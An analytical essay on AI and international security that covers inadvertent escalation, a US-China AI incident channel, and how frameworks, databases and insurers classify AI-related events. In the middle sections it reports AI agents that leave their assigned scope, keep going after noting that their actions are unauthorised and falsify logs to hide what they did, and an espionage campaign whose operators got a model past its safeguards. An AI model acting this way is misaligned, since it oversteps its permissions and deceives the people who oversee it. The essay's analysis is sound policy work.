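The event is an accident from the commander's perspective, even though the agent planned it step by step. The definition depends on whether the state's leaders decided to escalate, and they didn't. The agent's plan explains how the accident happened, just as a navigator's miscalculation might explain why a bomber reached the wrong city.

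"Unauthorised" is arguably a better description, but it wrongly suggests discipline as the remedy. Court-martialling a disobedient soldier can help deter others. With a software agent, the commander has to rely on the remedies for accidents, such as more testing, fewer permissions and a reliable way to stop it.

The intrusion would be less of an accident if the commander had expected something like it. Suppose tests showed that the agent left its assigned network on one mission in five, and the commander sent it anyway, hoping the rival would back down first. That would be brinkmanship, a deliberate policy even though nobody decides when the accident will happen.

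The rival would have trouble telling the ordered strike from the out-of-scope intrusion, because the radars go dark in both.

### Two programs that follow their rules

Escalation can also come from two automated systems that both work as designed. Suppose states A and B each run a program to defend their military networks. When either program detects probes from the other state, it probes computers there to find the source. A's officers have set their program to probe 1.5 computers for every one that B probes, and B's officers have set theirs to probe 1.2 for every one that A probes.

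One night A's program makes a routine check of 10 computers in B. B's program responds by probing 12 in A, and A's program responds by probing 18 in B. Each round trip multiplies the number of computers probed by 1.8, so after eight round trips A's program is probing about 1,100 of B's computers.

B's officers have also set their program to treat more than 1,000 probes as the start of an attack and to disable the servers that sent them. If a round trip takes one minute, B's program disables A's servers eight minutes after a routine check.

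This escalation is inadvertent rather than accidental. Nothing malfunctioned, and officers on both sides chose the rules, but neither side realised how the two rules would interact. Afterwards each government could point to records showing its own program responding to the other's.

The number of probes grows whenever the product of the two settings is greater than 1. A's setting of 1.5 would be harmless against a rival's setting of 0.6, because the product would be 0.9 and the exchange would die out. A therefore can't show that its program is safe by testing it alone, and B will probably keep its setting secret. A could put a firm limit on outgoing probes. It could also restrict automatic responses to actions inside its own network, such as disconnecting a computer, so that B's program has nothing to react to.

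Loops like this have already happened in commerce. In 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of a textbook on fly genetics to more than $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two rival states have no authority above them that could stop their programs.

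There is no well-documented case of two opposing military systems doing this. The nearest real events involve automation on one side only. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. However, the machines in a wargame behave as its designers and players assume they will, so the result is better evidence of what specialists expect than of what real systems would do.

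History also gives reason to doubt that wars start without anyone choosing them. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on the website of MIT's Center for International Studies, argues that "truly inadvertent wars are rare" and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. The disabled servers in the example are not yet a war, and A's leaders would still have to decide how to respond. Software is more likely to mislead leaders about who started a crisis than to start a war without them. Misleading them is still dangerous if they have only a few hours to decide.

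### First explanations

Governments have misread intrusions before. In February 1998, hackers broke into American military networks while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, which were mostly trying to pass a test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents had falsified logs to conceal their actions. An investigator who found the logs during those four days would have had good reason to suspect a criminal or a spy, because people who alter records usually know they are doing something wrong.

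American officials had the reverse problem in November 2026, when they had to explain a series of failures that an attacker might not have caused. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours because radar and radio links had become unstable at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. On 16 November a fault delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had technical trouble. Some of Apple's services failed on 17 November.

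Officials soon agreed this was not a cyberattack. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* says that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had not ruled one out on the first evening, but doesn't quote him. When the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was asked on 14 November whether a foreign nation had attacked, he said "we don't believe so", according to The Tribune's *Don't believe so*. Two days later, Mullin said on Fox News that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack.

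They were less consistent about AI. On 14 November, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related". In his Fox interview, Mullin then described a theory that programs that repair their own code were overrunning older systems. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presents this as Mullin's own view, but in the article he is quoting an unnamed contact in the technology industry when he says "I believe that it's the SI". ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that Mullin was relaying someone else's theory. Another Fortune headline of 17 November nevertheless described bank accounts as "under attack from rogue AI".

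The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) set out a common position on 18 November, ruling out a coordinated attack, state involvement and any other malign actor. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Admin Rules Out Cyberattack in Recent Technology Outage Series* quotes a different explanation from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said many institutions had learned of weaknesses in their systems and were taking those systems down to install fixes, and some had not restarted as expected. The summary of The Irish Times' *Rubio says US not ‘under systemic attack’ after series of tech outages* (2026) adds that AI had exposed the weaknesses. On this account, AI contributed indirectly by giving institutions more to fix quickly.

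That fits the largest outage badly, though it may be true of some of the others. In MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy explained that a contractor was replacing an old copper line due to go out of service. On 1 December Bedford told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a router without knowing that its fibre-optic line was faulty. This set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the underlying analysis as preliminary. IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026) reports equally ordinary causes given by the other companies, such as a hidden software defect at Microsoft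 and a software bug at JPMorgan, and none of these causes requires AI.

Mullin based his 98% figure on two observations, that officials had seen no suspicious traffic and that nobody had claimed responsibility. The first is decent evidence, but the second is much weaker, because nobody claimed responsibility for the attacks on Minnesota's water systems either, and an agent that had strayed from its task would have no reason to do so.

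Eighteen days passed between the grounding and Bedford's explanation. American officials could wait because they saw no enemy to retaliate against. In August 1964, after two American warships off Vietnam reported an attack that never happened, the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities without waiting. Morgan and colleagues observe that a deliberate response to false information resembles accidental escalation in some ways. AI may do the most damage in a crisis this way, when people who already expect an attack mistake a strange failure for one.

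### Threatening the principal

An AI agent has no territory, money or liberty to lose, so a threat of punishment can affect its conduct only through whoever it acts for. A written warning on a military server might stop some agents, but one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face continued after noting that its actions were arguably unauthorised.

Morgan and colleagues list three ways a state can deter deliberate escalation: threaten to punish it, make it unlikely to succeed, or make restraint more rewarding. They consider accidental escalation something to manage rather than deter. With AI agents, managing and deterring overlap, because a threat can't deter an accident but can persuade the agent's principal to take more care beforehand.

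How well this works depends heavily on attribution. Suppose closer supervision would cost a state $5 million and cut the chance of a serious out-of-scope intrusion from 10% to 2%. The victim threatens sanctions worth $100 million but would identify the state only half the time. Supervision then cuts the expected sanctions by $4 million (8% of $50 million), which is less than it costs. If the victim could identify the state 90% of the time, the saving would be $7.2 million and supervision would be worth paying for.

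The same threat gives the state a reason to hide an accident. When the chance of discovery is one half, staying silent costs $50 million on average and confessing costs $100 million. The victim could solve this by promising a penalty below $50 million for accidents that are reported promptly. But if that penalty were only $20 million, the state would confess to its accidents and again have little reason to prevent them, since supervision would save it just $1.6 million. A severe penalty for concealment would let the victim set a higher penalty for reported accidents, so that the state still had a reason to prevent them.

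These calculations depend on a principal that can compare the consequences of its choices and has something to lose. A government or a large AI company fits that description fairly well, but a thief who runs agents on stolen access keys doesn't, nor does a state that already expects war.

Good defences are more dependable here because they work regardless of intent. If a navy closes the weakness that leads to its radars, it keeps out both an agent ordered to attack them and one that arrived by accident from a shipping company. If a state instead sets its program to strike back at every intruder, hoping that the certainty of a response will deter deliberate attacks, the program will also retaliate against accidental intrusions. Morgan and colleagues warn more generally that measures against deliberate escalation can make accidents that provoke escalation more likely.

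### The US-China incident channel

A government that has had such an accident needs a quick and believable way to admit it. The United States and China announced a channel for this purpose on 25 September 2026. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, which the White House calls "SI incidents" and Beijing calls "AI incidents". InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out that month that the announcement gave no starting date, and that it was still unclear which incidents would qualify and what the two sides would tell each other.

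Later statements have added little. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance a wider dialogue on AI. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese summary of the summit promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks. Neither side said in any of these accounts that the channel was open. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

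The most detailed proposals for such a channel come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh wrote after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, explains why the existing lines are inadequate. A call on the defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. The people who answer may not know enough about AI to judge what they hear, and the two governments have no shared definitions to rely on.

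One proposal is a voluntary channel between American and Chinese civilian agencies, because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. The State Department could represent the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Staff would also exchange information in quiet times to keep the channel working.

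Specialists disagree about what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh would require a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but not the other two.

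A high threshold would spare officials many minor calls, but it is based on harm, and an intrusion can be dangerous without causing any. An agent that entered a radar network and broke nothing would fall below Chan's threshold, although the intrusion might lead a government to send a fleet to sea. It would be better to set a lower threshold for military networks, early-warning systems and power grids than for ordinary websites. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

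Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. Triolo said both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents. OpenAI did not discover until August that one of its agents had entered the Australian portal in June, so even a perfect channel between governments would have carried no warning before then.

Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution and intelligence out of the channel and deal with clearly hostile state attacks elsewhere. This should make it easier for both governments to join, but a government often can't tell whether an intrusion is hostile until it has asked. A government reporting its own agent could offer facts that the other side can check, such as which addresses the agent used and when its operators shut it down. If the intrusion stops at the stated minute, the reporting government has probably identified the right agent. That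 doesn't prove the intrusion was an accident, because a state could order an attack and then report a malfunction.

The channel is also unlikely to help much after an ordered probe, because the caller would have to admit to spying. It seems most useful for out-of-scope intrusions and catalytic attacks, in which both governments have a reason to compare evidence.

A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would give the channel a standing organisation. It suggests regular meetings to agree on definitions, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. For military AI in the physical world, the proposal would adapt existing defence channels, which would presumably then cover incidents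 such as a drone hitting the wrong ship.

The two programs went from a routine check to disabled servers in eight minutes, and no telephone call could have interrupted them. A call could still reach A's leaders before they decided how to respond, if somebody answered. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

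## How do risk frameworks, conflict databases and insurers classify these events?

Researchers list the ways AI could lead to war, database maintainers count conflicts and computer break-ins, and insurers decide which losses to pay for. They often classify the same event differently, mostly because they set out to answer different questions.

### Three lists of AI risks

*AI and International Security*, a 2023 study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats AI both as a danger in itself and as something that makes older dangers larger or smaller. Half of its taxonomy covers weaknesses of the technology: safety failures, attacks on AI systems, and mistakes people make when working with them. The other half covers AI's effects on global security, under the headings of miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.

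Miscalculation covers AI that misleads the people who decide whether to use force, for instance through a faulty intelligence report. Escalation covers AI that makes a conflict worse, intentionally or not. Proliferation covers both the spread of AI software and its use to spread other weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

One of Puscas's examples is a surveillance drone patrolling near a contested border. Its navigation software fails over a cluttered landscape, and the drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace at a tense moment. The failure belongs under safety and the neighbour's reaction under escalation. Puscas acknowledges that her categories overlap. She wrote the taxonomy to help diplomats design confidence-building measures, and the overlap does little harm for that purpose because diplomats could discuss both better testing and a hotline.

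A more serious gap is that her cybersecurity heading covers attacks on AI systems, while GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, was mostly an attack by one. The heading fits the start of the campaign, when the operators tricked Claude past its safeguards, but not the thefts that followed.

*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), written for Britain's defence and foreign ministries, instead keeps the familiar kinds of competition and conflict, from sub-threshold operations to conventional and nuclear war. It examines how military AI would change each of them and how it would affect different actors, such as superpowers, smaller states and armed groups. This treats AI mainly as a modifier of other risks, though the paper's list of priorities also includes the safety of a future artificial general intelligence.

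The framework includes opportunities as well as risks, because the same technology may help or hurt a country depending on how quickly it adapts. The study took only a month and drew on interviews with 54 officials and specialists. One of its main findings was "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects, so the priorities are a first attempt that the ministries would need to revise.

Black and colleagues call an impact "significant" if it could put a country at a disadvantage in sub-threshold competition, "severe" if it could do so in a conventional war, and "catastrophic" if it could threaten the country's existence. This scale deserves some caution because it assumes that a disadvantage in conventional war is more harmful than one in sub-threshold competition. A sub-threshold campaign that stopped a thousand water plants could easily do more damage than a brief conventional clash at a border.

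*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, classifies the risks by how AI could lead to war. In four of the six paths, AI changes the circumstances in which people choose war. It might shift the balance of power and tempt the stronger side to attack, or frighten a rival into attacking before the shift is complete. It might make aggression seem to require less sacrifice, or cause enough economic upheaval that leaders start a conflict abroad to distract their voters. The other two paths start with a fault in AI itself, which takes an unintended military action or gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

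Burdette and his colleagues think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight provides a further check. These restraints work better on some paths than others. Nuclear deterrence can discourage a leader from attacking but can't prevent a drone from malfunctioning. For accidents, their conclusion therefore depends mostly on what leaders do afterwards.

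The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal caused no military crisis, which fits that conclusion. But they are weak evidence for it, because neither involved a military system or a hostile government.

### Counting the same risk twice

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 4% chance of a border war next year without AI and a 6% chance with it. Its regional desk enters 6% under "interstate war", and its technology desk enters 2% under "AI". Anyone who adds the two entries gets 8%, although the ministry's own estimate is 6%.

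Overlapping headings cause the same error. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a book chapter, considers whether AI could make forces more lethal, alter the balance between offence and defence, accelerate proliferation and empower non-state groups. An armed group's purchase of a hundred cheap attack drones with targeting software could appear under all four headings. That is fine in a discussion of consequences, but scoring each heading and adding the scores would count the purchase four times.

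Risk is harder to divide among causes that work only in combination. Suppose the ministry expects a war only if a false AI warning arrives during a crisis, and thinks there is a 2% chance of both happening together. Preventing either the crisis or the false warning would remove the whole 2%. The diplomats and the engineers could therefore each truthfully claim that they can remove two percentage points of risk, but their claims add up to four points when the total risk is only two.

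The ministry can avoid this by counting each possible war once and recording its causes separately. It can then say that AI contributes to a third of the risk of war without adding that third to the total.

### A model of smaller wars

Kempkey and colleagues face the same problem on a larger scale in their August 2026 paper on "non-great-power conflict", which includes civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states, and wars between a great power and a smaller one. Like "conventional", the category is defined only by what it excludes, in this case war between great powers, so it covers both the war in Ukraine and cartel violence in Mexico.

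Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers, on the assumption that smaller conflicts are a much less important source of catastrophe. Kempkey and colleagues test that assumption against the alternative that the two kinds of conflict are within a factor of ten of each other in importance. They consider three ways smaller conflicts could contribute to catastrophe: by making great-power war more likely, worsening catastrophic terrorism, or increasing the harm from losing control of advanced AI.

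For direct escalation to great-power war, they multiply four terms:

Rate of smaller conflicts × share that draws in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalates × (1 − share that somebody manages to de-escalate)

They write the result as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one. Because the first term is a rate, the product is better read as an expected number of great-power wars per year.

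The paper puts no numbers into the formula, but a hypothetical example shows how it works. Suppose there are 60 smaller conflicts a year, close to the 61 that UCDP recorded in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. If great powers back opposing sides in 10% of them, and 20% of those create serious pressure to escalate, there are 1.2 dangerous cases a year. If leaders de-escalate 99% of these, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.012 a year, or about one every 83 years.

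If the success rate of de-escalation falls from 99% to 98%, the expected number doubles. Raising the share of conflicts that draw in great powers from 10% to 11% increases the expected number by only a tenth. With numbers like these, AI's effect on crisis management matters far more than its effect on how often great powers get involved.

This fits the paper's reading of the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. They had hours to decide, established ways of talking to each other, and some distance from the groups they armed. AI could give leaders less time to decide and spread convincing fakes during a crisis, though it could also improve early warning.

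Some of the evidence cited for high risk is only loosely related to proxy wars. It includes 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but a false alarm can happen without a proxy war. A better figure comes from the political scientist Paul Huth, who studied 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending allies. In 41.4% of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

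The fact that no proxy war became a superpower war doesn't settle the matter either. If there were 50 proxy wars and each had a 5% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did. The count of zero also depends on which countries are considered great powers. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years, and the Correlates of War project, an academic database, counts China as a major power from 1950. By that definition, the Korean War had already grown from a smaller war into a great-power war.

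A separate formula covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the share that turn into war, and then by an "instability effect" from smaller conflicts, where 1 means no effect. If a crisis occurs every five years and 2% of crises lead to war, the yearly risk is 0.4%, and an instability effect of 1.5 raises it to 0.6%. Smaller conflicts could raise the risk by damaging trust or alliances, or by serving as testing grounds for weapons that rivals then feel they have to match.

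Adding the results of the two formulas could count some wars twice. For example, a historical crisis rate would include 1973, when American forces went on alert during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, but the direct formula also covers that kind of crisis.

Kempkey and colleagues estimate terrorism risk by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by their success rate and severity. They think skills learned in war zones mainly raise the success rate. AI help with planning could raise both the success rate and the number of attempts, but attackers would still have to obtain materials and carry out the attack. The paper has no formula for loss of control because the evidence is too thin. It suggests that armies under pressure may deploy unreliable systems early, that fragile states may give AI jobs their officials can no longer do, and that war makes failures harder to notice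 and stop.

Five variables recur across these routes: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, how threatening the great powers find each other, the spread of capabilities, and the erosion of norms. Kempkey and colleagues consider them the best targets for policy, because improving one could reduce several risks at once. Double counting is also most likely with these variables. The spread of military AI, for instance, contributes both to arms races and to more capable terrorists, so treating arms races and terrorism as independent trends counts that spread twice. But the routes may also reinforce one another, which separate estimates would miss. The paper describes both problems but doesn't estimate which is larger.

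The paper concludes that the evidence poorly supports dismissing the effect of smaller conflicts on great-power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more study. But it estimates only the direction of each change, not the size. It would be right about the direction even if smaller conflicts raised the yearly risk of great-power war only from 0.50% to 0.51%. It also doesn't estimate the risk from great-power conflict, so it can't show that this risk is less than ten times the risk from smaller conflicts. It makes a good case for measuring that gap. Every route it describes assumes that smaller states and armed groups will get access to sufficiently capable AI.

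### What conflict databases count

UCDP counts conflicts that have already happened. A conflict involving a state must have two organised parties, at least one of them a government, with a stated disagreement over government or territory, which UCDP calls an incompatibility. Their use of armed force against each other must cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. If there are at least 1,000 deaths in the year, UCDP calls the conflict a war. Non-state conflicts and one-sided violence also require at least 25 deaths, but no stated incompatibility.

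Battle-related deaths include civilians caught in the fighting, but not people who later die of hunger or disease. A cyberattack on a city's water supply that led to a cholera outbreak could therefore kill hundreds of people without adding to the count.

These rules apply to autonomous weapons in the same way as to any others. A soldier killed by a drone in search mode counts the same as one killed by a rifle, as long as researchers can tell which party sent the drone. This keeps the figures comparable over decades, but it also means nobody can use the conflict dataset to find out how many people autonomous weapons have killed.

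The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a database run by a group of research institutes, records breaches of computer security rather than deaths. It includes incidents with a political dimension, such as an attack on a ministry or one by a state-linked group. Its coders record the initiator's country and whether the initiator was a state, a group with suspected state ties, another group, an individual or unknown. They also record who attributed the incident and on what basis, so a user can distinguish a security company's report from a government's accusation.

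The "initiator" is thus whoever a public source has held responsible. Coders don't do their own forensic investigation, so the data are only as accurate as the published attributions. This could distort trends if AI makes attackers harder to identify. If states carried out 100 intrusions every year, and investigators publicly attributed 80 of them one year but only 50 the next, a chart of state attacks would show a fall of more than a third, although the actual number of intrusions hadn't changed.

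The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies AI events by harm. Under its 2024 definitions, an AI *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's machines, that is an incident, but if someone stops it after it enters the hospital's network and before it affects anything, the event may be only a hazard.

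The definition of an incident includes intended uses, so a drone that kills someone qualifies whether or not that person was the intended target. The monitor draws on news reports, so its coverage is broad but depends on events being publicized. The intrusion into the Medicare portal stayed out of the news for months, so the monitor would have missed it at the time.

### Merck's claim and the war exclusion

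Insurers also have to classify these events, and mistakes can be very expensive for them. Most property policies exclude war because it can damage more buildings at once than any insurer could pay for.

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It infected more than 40,000 computers at Merck, an American drug company, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018. Merck's property insurance covered the loss of data and software, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

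A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges held that the exclusion covered military action and did not extend to a cyberattack on a civilian accounting company and its customers, whoever was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear their appeal.

The exclusion's wording was old, and courts generally read unclear exclusions in the customer's favour. Insurers responded by writing clearer ones. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its underwriters that standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 had to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. Policies also had to set out how the two sides would attribute an attack to a state, and whether they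 covered computers outside the affected country.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the underwriters, published four model clauses in November 2021 and revised them in January 2023. The strictest excludes losses from any state cyber operation, however small. The most generous excludes losses from an operation only if it is part of a war or does major harm to a state's essential services or security. If the operation is not part of a war, that clause still covers the customer's computers in countries that were not seriously affected.

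The choice of clause could have changed the outcome of Merck's claim for NotPetya losses. The attack disrupted banks, ministries and transport in Ukraine, which an insurer could call major harm to the state. Under the strictest clause, Merck would probably have lost once the insurers proved Russia's role. Under the most generous one, its computers in New Jersey might still have been covered, unless the insurers showed that NotPetya was part of Russia's war in eastern Ukraine.

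Under the 2021 clauses, attribution depended mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had blamed another state. This gave insurers a clear answer but left customers dependent on diplomacy, since a government may know who attacked and choose not to say. Under the 2023 version, both sides are to consider any objectively reasonable evidence, which may include an official accusation, and the insurer still has the burden of proof. An alternative set of 2023 clauses omits the attribution paragraph.

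None of these clauses mentions AI, but their wording is broad enough for most attacks that use it. The 2023 wording applies to the use of a computer system "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state" to disrupt systems or to copy or destroy information. An army that sends an AI agent to disable a power grid clearly fits this wording. If the army sent the agent only to read public statistics and it shut down a hospital instead, the customer could argue that the state hadn't used the system *to* disrupt anything. As with the ban on force, the answer may depend on whether the state has to intend the harm, and a court might well interpret an unclear clause in the customer's favor.

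AI also makes it easier for attackers other than states to cause very large losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a $2 million cyber loss. It expects to pay about $200 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will rarely pay much more than $250 million. A single campaign that hits 3,000 of the hospitals would cost it $6 billion. A foreign army or a criminal with a thousand AI agents could cause that loss, but the exclusion for state-backed attacks would protect the insurer only if the attacker was the army.

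The best-known AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026 are in liability insurance, which pays when a customer harms someone else. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broad AI exclusion for some of its liability policies in 2025. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions depend on whether AI contributed to the harm, whereas the war clauses depend on whether a state was behind it. The AI exclusions would matter more to the liability insurance of a company whose AI agent had damaged a hospital than to the hospital's own cyber insurance.

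### Four events in nine schemes

The table classifies the same four events under each scheme, because this makes the differences easiest to see. The autonomous strike is hypothetical. A medium-sized state sends a drone to search for military trucks near a disputed border, and the drone crosses the border and kills 12 of a neighbour's soldiers. The state that sent the drone calls the strike an accident, and the neighbour can't check whether that is true. The other three events are real: GTG-1002, the July 2026 intrusions in Taiwan, and the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare statistics portal.

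The entries come from applying the published rules to the known facts, so an organisation's own coders might classify an event differently. A dash means the event falls outside the scheme.

| Scheme | Autonomous strike | GTG-1002 | Taiwan intrusions | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR taxonomy | Escalation, and safety if the drone failed | Perhaps proliferation | Proliferation | Safety |
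| Framework for the UK government | Conventional conflict | Sub-threshold | Sub-threshold, or empowered non-state group | – |
| Six paths to war | Accident, if the sender is telling the truth | – | – | – |
| Model of smaller wars | Possible smaller conflict | – | Spread of capabilities | – |
| UCDP | 12 of the 25 deaths needed | – | – | – |
| EuRepoC | – | State-linked group, China | Unknown | Private company, United States |
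| OECD monitor | Incident | Incident | Incident and hazard | Hazard, perhaps incident |
| Cyber insurance, strictest clause | – | Excluded if the insurer proves China's role | Excluded if the insurer proves a state's role | Covered |
| Cyber insurance, most generous clause | – | Covered | Covered | Covered |

"Covered" means only that the war exclusion doesn't apply. The victim would still need a policy that pays for that kind of loss.

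The strike has no entry in EuRepoC because nobody broke into a computer, and cyber insurance doesn't cover soldiers' deaths. UCDP would list a conflict if the two states have stated their dispute over the border and at least 13 more people die in clashes between them in the same year. Under two of the AI schemes, the classification depends on whether the drone malfunctioned or the sender intended the attack, which the neighbour can't establish.

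UCDP's row is blank for GTG-1002 because the operation killed nobody. It also fits none of the six paths to war, since governments usually tolerate ordinary espionage. "Perhaps proliferation" is the closest fit in the UNIDIR taxonomy, because the operators repurposed a commercial agent, but that heading hardly describes a spying campaign. The EuRepoC classification and the strict insurance clause both depend on the link to China. The results could still differ, because a coder can record the attribution and note that it came from Anthropic, while an insurer would have to prove it in court.

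The database correctly lists the initiator in the Taiwan case as unknown, because nobody has publicly identified the attacker. The framework for the UK government has two possible entries for the same reason. Proliferation and the spread of capabilities fit either way, since anyone could download the agent programs. The OECD has two entries because the theft of personnel records was a harm, while scanning energy companies for weaknesses only made harm more plausible.

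The Medicare portal case fits UNIDIR's safety heading fairly well, because the agent did something its makers didn't intend. It falls outside the British framework, which covers military uses of AI, and outside the six paths, where the accidents are all military. The model of smaller wars covers loss of control, but only where a conflict makes it more likely or harder to stop. The OECD classification depends on whether unauthorised access is itself a harm. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, so "hazard" seems the better label unless someone shows that the access violated protected rights.

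EuRepoC's entry for Medicare is the easiest to misread. "United States" would be correct as the initiator's country, because OpenAI is an American company, but nothing suggests the American government was behind the intrusion. A researcher who counted incidents by country without checking the initiator's category would list it as an American attack on an ally.
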